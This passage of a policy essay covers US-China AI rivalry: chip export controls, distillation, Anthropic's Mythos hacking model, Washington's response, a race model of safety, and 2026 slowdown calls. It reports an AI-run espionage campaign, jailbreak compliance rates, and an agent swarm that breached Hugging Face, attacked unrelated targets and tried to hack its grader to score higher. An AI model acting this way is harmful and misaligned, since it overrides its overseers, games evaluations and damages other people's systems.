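The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the conditions of the January 2026 decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller had to show that the exports would not delay any American order. It could send China at most half as many of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve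 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The controls still had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a company called Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres in Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to Chinese technology firms. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, and for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

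The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule by the danger that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The critic in the Cairo Review had argued against an earlier rule of this kind on the grounds that no Chinese military company would send secret data to a foreign data centre. That is probably true, but a company can train a general model abroad without secret data and let the army use it later in China. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use, which suggests that officials tried to target the dangers they named.

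The rule's timing had more to do with a scandal than with any new discovery about Chinese AI. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned a week earlier amid allegations that included an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pushed for action on Megaspeed for months and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In January, Kessler had said that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

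The next day Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its total revenue as reported by Xinhua. Nvidia gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been limiting imports to make the country less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the government's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

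Those chips complicate both sides' arguments. Nvidia's plan works only if China is willing to depend on American chips, and the Chinese government was not. Anthropic had warned that China would use such chips to catch up, but a government in a desperate race to AGI would be unlikely to leave 600,000 of them in storage. Chinese officials may have been bargaining or counting on companies to rent chips abroad, but the episode fits better with the view that China's leaders are planning for the long term.

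### Did the controls slow Chinese labs?

R1 is weak evidence about whether the chip export controls had worked by the time it was released. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some of which were legal to buy at the time and some of which were probably smuggled. Amodei thought this was a third to a half of what the largest American companies had. He argued that the controls could stop China from getting a million chips but were never going to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands.

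The evidence since then is better. Chinese companies paid to rent chips in Southeast Asia, and several of the largest each bought about 10,000 H200s when they could, so they clearly wanted more computing power than they had at home. But with far fewer chips than American labs, they had kept their best models only months behind for almost two years, and The Cairo Review's essay reports that even Schmidt has more or less conceded that the controls failed. Chhabra asked senators where the United States would be without the controls, and nobody can answer that with confidence. The chip shortage probably limits the number of experiments Chinese labs can run and customers they can serve more than the quality of their best model.

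Export controls probably reduce the danger of a Chinese army with better AI somewhat, and they also help American developers stay ahead of their competitors. It is much less certain that they reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because so far nothing requires American companies to use their lead to work on safety.

### Self-sufficiency and safety talks

Critics say the controls encourage China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American limits on chipmaking machines "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American suppliers, whom Chinese companies no longer trusted. China had already been investing in its own chips for more than a decade, as Chhabra points out, so the controls sped up an existing effort.

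The United States has responded by controlling more of the supply chain. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how it first blocked the chips, then the machines that make them, and then the parts for those machines. In February 2026, the Commerce Department fined the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for illegal exports to China, a month after opening the way for H200 sales there. Selling chips while withholding the machines is a consistent policy, and close to what the commission recommended in 2021. The policy gives Chinese companies a reason to keep buying chips and makes it harder for them to stop, but it also gives them more computing power now, which is what Anthropic fears.

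The Cairo Review's essay also objects that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China and that the controls have blocked progress towards them. It notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". It also warns that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

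Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as far as he knew, American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China had met little interest. He thought only a truly convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilization might change this, and he told people who wanted a pause to make producing that evidence their first task. China did show some interest in February 2025, when it presented a network of AI safety organizations at the Paris summit. American and Chinese officials also held talks in July 2026 despite the controls, and distillation was one of the things they disagreed about.

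### Copying by distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

After R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Amodei took no position at the time, but noted that a distilled model often picks up the mannerisms of the original, which might one day provide a reliable test for distillation. By December 2025 Anthropic was making the accusation too. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese labs used distillation to "freeload" on American research and make up for their shortage of chips.

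On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the July talks, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one reason among several.

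The second view seems more likely. Amodei had a commercial reason to belittle DeepSeek, yet he credited it with "genuine and impressive innovations" in the model underlying R1, though he took the company's account of the training at face value. A company that mainly copies can stay close behind the leader but cannot pass it by copying alone. So the more the official is right about distillation, the less reason there is to fear that China is about to overtake the United States, a point that supporters of a race rarely mention.

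Distillation is also dangerous because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without the safeguards its maker built around them. Companies can reduce this danger by looking for accounts that harvest answers on a large scale. Like better protection for model weights, this works against criminals as well as foreign companies. It also protects the companies' investment, which is legitimate. However, some companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder, which also hides it from outside researchers.

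A general ban on distillation would be harder to defend, since it would also protect the largest American developers from smaller American ones. OpenAI asked the government to let it train on other people's copyrighted work without paying, while its own terms restrict what others may train on. Copyright and contract are different areas of law, but the contrast makes it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the complaint.

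### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

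The risk depends on how a company uses the model. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's own app gives DeepSeek data that the Chinese government could demand, but a company that runs the downloaded model on its own computers does not. The developer may still have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, which is very hard to rule out by testing. That is a good reason to use a different model in a power station or for a defence contract. The chairs' proposal would reduce the danger with modest drawbacks.

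The case for a ban is much weaker when a company uses a Chinese model to answer questions about restaurant deliveries. A wider ban would mostly force such companies to pay more to American developers, who would no longer face their cheapest competitors. It would not stop the people most likely to misuse a model, who can download it regardless of the rules for contractors. The chairs also want the United States to develop more of its own open-weight models. These would make American businesses less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but criminals could download them just as easily.

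## Claude Mythos and other disclosures of AI hacking ability

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used one of its models to break into companies and government agencies. Five months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not offer it to the public. In both cases Anthropic had built the model it was warning about. People soon cited Mythos as a reason both to make safety tests compulsory and to keep China further behind in AI.

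### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each attack.

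The model also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or reporting public information as a secret it had stolen. Anthropic first wrote that the model made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands in total, often several per second.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that LeCun thought Anthropic was frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A month before the report came out, David Sacks had similarly blamed Anthropic for a "state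 regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

The espionage case is a poor argument against open models, because the attackers used a closed one that Anthropic runs on its own computers. In its announcement, Anthropic asked for better detection, stronger safeguards and more information sharing between companies, but Murphy asked for regulation. LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta had built its AI strategy on open-weight models. Amodei answered the general charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation ends in capture, while people elsewhere think it restrains companies and helps ordinary people. He thought both views too simple, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

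Security specialists made the more damaging complaint that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the hacking campaign, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list these so that other organizations can check whether the same people have attacked them. The security firm Volexity had included them a month earlier in a report on hackers it linked to China and believed were using AI. Without such traces from Anthropic, outsiders could not check how much of the work the AI had done or who was behind it. They therefore could not produce the disinterested analysis that Thrall and Cramer use as their yardstick for threat inflation.

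Anthropic asked why anyone should keep releasing models that spies can use in this way. It answered that the same abilities make the models essential for defence, and that its own investigators had relied on Claude to sort through the evidence. This may well be right, but Anthropic sells such models and so has a reason to want it to be true.

### What Mythos found and who could use it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described.

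Claude Mythos's hacking skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, so any company that builds a better programming model can expect a similar increase in hacking skill.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests. It wanted defenders to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, got access first, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

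Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had by then found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

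Finding flaws protects users only once they are repaired, and repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The programme was still in its early weeks, and developers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it.

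Anthropic clearly stood to gain from the programme. The partners were large potential customers, and in the same weeks the company launched Claude Security, a product that scans code using its public models. But it gave up the income from selling its best model to everyone else. Although Glasswing was good advertising, it was not a captured warning, because early access for defenders directly reduces the danger Anthropic had described.

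Anthropic also argued, in the same announcement that presented the evidence, that the new hacking abilities were "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead".

### How good was it?

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model.

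The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but that nobody yet knew how it would do against good defences. Mythos failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, although a newer version later completed both. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend.

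Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser. Its engineers wrote that "an elite human researcher" could have found any of them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But no human team could have found so many so quickly.

Sceptics argued that cheaper models could do much the same. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a specialist in testing systems for weaknesses, examines the better-known study, by the security company AISLE. AISLE gave eight models the relevant piece of code and detailed hints. The essay reports that all eight recognized a simple flaw, but only one fully explained a subtler one. When another company, Semgrep, gave several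 models the right files without the hints, none found either flaw. AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, relied on AISLE's study when he called Mythos hype, and he advises the company.

The sceptics' other evidence is stronger. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had Mythos scan his code, and it found one minor flaw. Other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more, though that may also mean there were few left to find. On general hacking tests, GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, did about as well as Mythos for less money.

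Mythos was clearly ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack. It reached the most severe level on a test called ExploitBench for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. The essay treats this as some of the best evidence for Anthropic's claims, but does not mention that Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench. That support is as relevant as Schneier's work for AISLE, though it does not prove bias.

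The danger was real, then, and Anthropic described it mostly accurately. But Mythos was the best of several strong models rather than something wholly new, which weakens any policy that depends on only one company or country having it. Anthropic itself predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many others would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

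### The argument in Washington

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called the chief executives of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. As Binkley and O'Brien (2026) recount in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, Bessent said some banks were better protected than others and he wanted them to compare methods. The administration also began drafting an executive order under which the government would examine the most powerful models before release.

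President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left the White House, and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

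This is an example of the change of question Kaufmann describes. Bankers and officials had been asking how to protect American computers from a new kind of tool, and testing had wide support as an answer. Trump instead addressed whether testing would help China. It was odd for Mythos to prompt that fear, since the model was American and no Chinese company had shown anything as good.

Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final order gave the government 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Companies could also decline to take part. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order itself, states that nothing in the section on testing authorizes a compulsory licence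 for new models. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use secret tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

Most of the order concerned defence. It told agencies to protect their networks faster, set up a clearing house where government and industry could coordinate fixes for software flaws, and promised better tools for rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities. These measures fit the evidence well, because most of the danger Mythos revealed was in old software that nobody had fixed.

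Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration took the much harsher step of ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The order applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

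Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the findings behind the complaint, which came from Amazon. She wrote that they involved requests for help with defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The security expert Alex Stamos helped organize a letter asking the government to lift the ban. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he says that Mythos is probably the best model for finding flaws but not an "unbeatable cyber God".

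The ban closely followed a threat logic. Because it sorted users by nationality, as written it would have stopped a Canadian hospital from checking its software but not an American criminal from attacking that software. The administration also had an open quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. It is hard to know how much this quarrel influenced the ban, but Anthropic had reason to object that the order followed no clear public procedure.

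The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be hard while officials might switch off its products. The ban had little to do with testing, but it led at least one company to agree to something close to the testing that Trump had refused to require.

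### What people wanted because of Mythos

Some lawyers and researchers thought voluntary arrangements were the main problem. A writer at Just Security was relieved that Anthropic had held Mythos back but alarmed that governments had to rely on the company's goodwill, especially after reports that unauthorized users had accessed the model. The writer pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which puts binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

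Amodei came to a similar view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay written after the June order, he explains that he favoured disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Mythos convinced him that it was time for binding regulation like that for aviation. Outside experts would test whether each model above a certain size could help with hacking or biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up AI research in ways that worsen those risks. The government could block any model that failed.

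Amodei's essay also proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China published three weeks before the June order, makes a fuller version of this case. The table compares what each of these requests would do about the danger that Mythos had revealed.

| Who | What they wanted | Likely effect on AI hacking |
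|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in April | Early access for those who maintain important software | Defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them |
| AI Security Institute | Prompt updates, access controls and good records in every organization | Helps against any attacker, with or without AI |
| White House | Faster defence of networks, AI tools for local services, voluntary testing | Helps defenders; the testing depends on companies agreeing to it |
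| Just Security | Binding law for makers of general-purpose models | Could keep unsafe models off the market where the law applies |
| Amodei | Compulsory outside tests and a power to block release | The same, for the four named risks |
| Anthropic, in May | Tighter chip controls, action on distillation, exports and faster adoption of American AI | May delay comparable Chinese models; does nothing about misuse of American ones |

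### How people in China responded

Chinese security specialists took Mythos seriously. One analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic used the line as evidence of the model's power, but it is equally good evidence that the demonstration frightened a rival.

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company Qihoo 360 and sits on China's top political advisory body, made the most public response, in late June, while the American ban on foreign users was still in force. According to Quartz (2026), Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could look for weaknesses in Chinese systems whenever they liked and China could not do the same. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) explains that he was commenting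 more on who could use the model than on what it could do.

Zhou then presented two tools, one to find flaws and one to automate defence. He estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, and planned to close the gap by having many AI agents work together. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports his claim that the first tool had already flagged 3,432 flaws. The company had earlier claimed to have found about 1,000 with the help of AI, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Such counts mean little until outsiders check them, and Zhou gains customers from Chinese fear of Mythos, much as American companies gain from fear of China.

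His complaint still has some merit. The Glasswing partners mostly look after software that Americans and their allies depend on, and nobody had offered Chinese companies the same help, although Chinese users are also safer when Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox and Mozilla fixes it. Anthropic restricted the model as a precaution and Washington barred foreigners from it for national security reasons, but the two restrictions probably looked alike to someone in Beijing. This is the security dilemma that Rosenberg describes, except that it arises from limits on who can use a model rather than from a weapon.

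### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May, the week that Trump took technology executives to a summit with Xi Jinping. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Communist Party uses them to repress people at home, hack targets abroad and win customers in poorer countries.

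Anthropic discusses Mythos in the paper under the heading "wake-up call" and asks readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first. The Communist Party would have had early access to a system that finds security flaws on its own, and could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that models will now improve faster because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so the chance to secure a lead may soon pass.

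Sputnik and R1 had alarmed Americans because a rival had done something impressive. With Mythos, an American company had done it, and the paper argues for urgency because of what would have happened if it had not. The counterfactual is reasonable, given the espionage campaign of 2025 and China's long record of hacking. But Mythos could equally be a sign that the United States had time to be careful.

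The paper calls for the government to close the gaps in chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote exports of American AI. It also presents faster adoption of AI by business and government in democracies as desirable. Anthropic would profit from all of these because it needs chips, objects to being copied, and sells AI.

Its safety argument is that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A week after the paper appeared, Trump gave exactly that reason for refusing to sign an order on testing. The paper argues that a large American lead would remove this excuse. Anthropic also thinks that the United States can best persuade China to take safety seriously from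 a position of strength.

The paper adds evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results in the previous year. In an American government test that used a common way around safeguards, an updated version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release powerful models as open weights, so anyone can strip out the safeguards. If such a company reached Mythos's level first, the consequences could be bad for everybody, including people in China.

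Futerman's objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, that a government that gets ahead may not slow down, applies here too. None of the three policies requires an American company to use its lead for safety. In the paper's hopeful future, the lead is still growing in 2028, and nobody has given up any of it to slow down. Democracies have "breathing room" to write rules, but *2028* does not call for any rules for American laboratories in the meantime. Amodei's essay does, and the two documents together make a better case than *2028* alone. By the autumn, Anthropic was also calling for a slower pace.

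Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and OODA Loop reports that Amodei thought Chinese developers might be among them. A lead that policy might establish by 2028 would therefore come too late to contain this ability, though it could matter for later and more dangerous ones.

The paper is also unclear about whose interests it would protect. It refers to the "risks to humanity" from authoritarian governments with powerful AI, but its remedies all strengthen one group of countries. Hobson and Corry had warned that powerful states may present their own interests as everyone's. Anthropic can reply that humanity really would be worse off if dictators had the best AI. Many people would agree but still want to know what the democracies intend to do with their lead.

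### A model of an unsafe race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first issued in 2013, gives a mathematical form to the claim that a close race makes developers careless. In its model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone.

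How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, this is the team's enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by *d*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The team behind has two options:

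- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected value is about *s* − *d*.
- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the loser values that at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).

The team behind will accept defeat as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves −*es* ≥ −*d*, which means that *s* can be no more than *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, and safety cannot exceed 1. Its safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*. (If the teams choose at the same moment, some less safe outcomes are also stable, and the formula gives the safest. A leader that could commit itself first would choose it.)

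With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The team behind then gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to drop its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it, while defeat is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the risk of disaster disappears.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
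|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

The first two rows illustrate Anthropic's argument. A longer lead lets the leader be careful, and in this model it chooses to be, without any law, because a disaster would hurt it too. The last two rows illustrate the critics' argument. If a campaign to extend the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 also raises enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 0.9, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.33 and everyone is worse off. A government raises *e* when it describes its rival's success as the end of freedom, as does an analyst in Beijing who compares a rival's model to a nuclear weapon.

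Armstrong and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. To see why, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5, and neither team knows even its own capability. Both are taking full precautions, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by about 0.01, and each defeat turned into a victory is worth 0.5 more to it, a gain of 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI would be 0.01 less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005. Cutting safety therefore gains it nothing, so both teams keep taking full precautions.

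If the teams then learn that one of them leads by 0.2, the leader's safety drops from 1 to 0.4. If they learn that the lead is 0.5 or more, its safety stays at 1, but a lead that large occurs only a quarter of the time. With full information, the winner's safety averages about 0.58 across all possible leads. Safety falls when the teams learn that the race is close, because the team behind then knows that a small sacrifice of safety would put it in front.

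Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They concluded that information about a rival's capabilities does not always make a race more dangerous, and its effect depends on conditions such as how decisive an advantage is. In the original model, the smallest edge guarantees victory, so a team that finds that it is slightly behind has a strong incentive to take the extra risk. That incentive is weaker when an edge only improves the odds of winning.

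These results make publicity about Mythos hard to judge. Mythos suggested a large American lead, which is fairly safe to reveal according to this theory. Anthropic's statements that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind", and that others would catch up within a year, described the kind of race that is dangerous to reveal. Silence would not have hidden the race, since anyone can compare the models that companies sell, and it would have left thousands of software flaws unrepaired. The theory does not account for the benefit of repairing them, because it treats information only as news about who is winning.

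It also assumes a finish line, which Anthropic rejects. *2028* describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" that no one wins for good. In such a contest, a team that loses one round can try again, so it has less reason to risk everything for speed. But a lead of 12 to 24 months is then worth less than the paper suggests.

The race model's most awkward implication for Anthropic is that a leader has to worry about whichever rival is most likely to overtake it, even if that rival is American. In the spring of 2026, the closest rival to Mythos was GPT-5.5, from another San Francisco company. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trails the leader by 0.5 with enmity of 0.5, and an American one trails by 0.05 with enmity of only 0.2. If the Chinese laboratory were the only rival, the leader could choose full safety. The American one limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and export controls can't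 widen the gap between two American companies.

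## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the answer from Washington

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted to hold China back without slowing any American company. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all the leading AI companies, including his own, slow down, and the heads of two rivals backed him. President Trump called the danger a hoax and warned that China would benefit. By the end of the month he had nevertheless signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies.

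### From a staff petition to Amodei's essay

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled Sam Altman, who paused the training of OpenAI's models. He later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

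By the end of July, researchers at OpenAI had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Many Anthropic employees, including some senior leaders, also signed it. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Such tools matter because no company will want to slow down unless it can check that its competitors are slowing down too.

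By the start of September, Anthropic had made temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that he also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and serious controls. About a week later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which worried him more than its limited damage might suggest. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thought that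 a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei presented that forecast as his opinion. The evidence of misbehaviour is firmer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the attack, and Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

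Amodei had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were misbehaving in ways researchers could study. He believed an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

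His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
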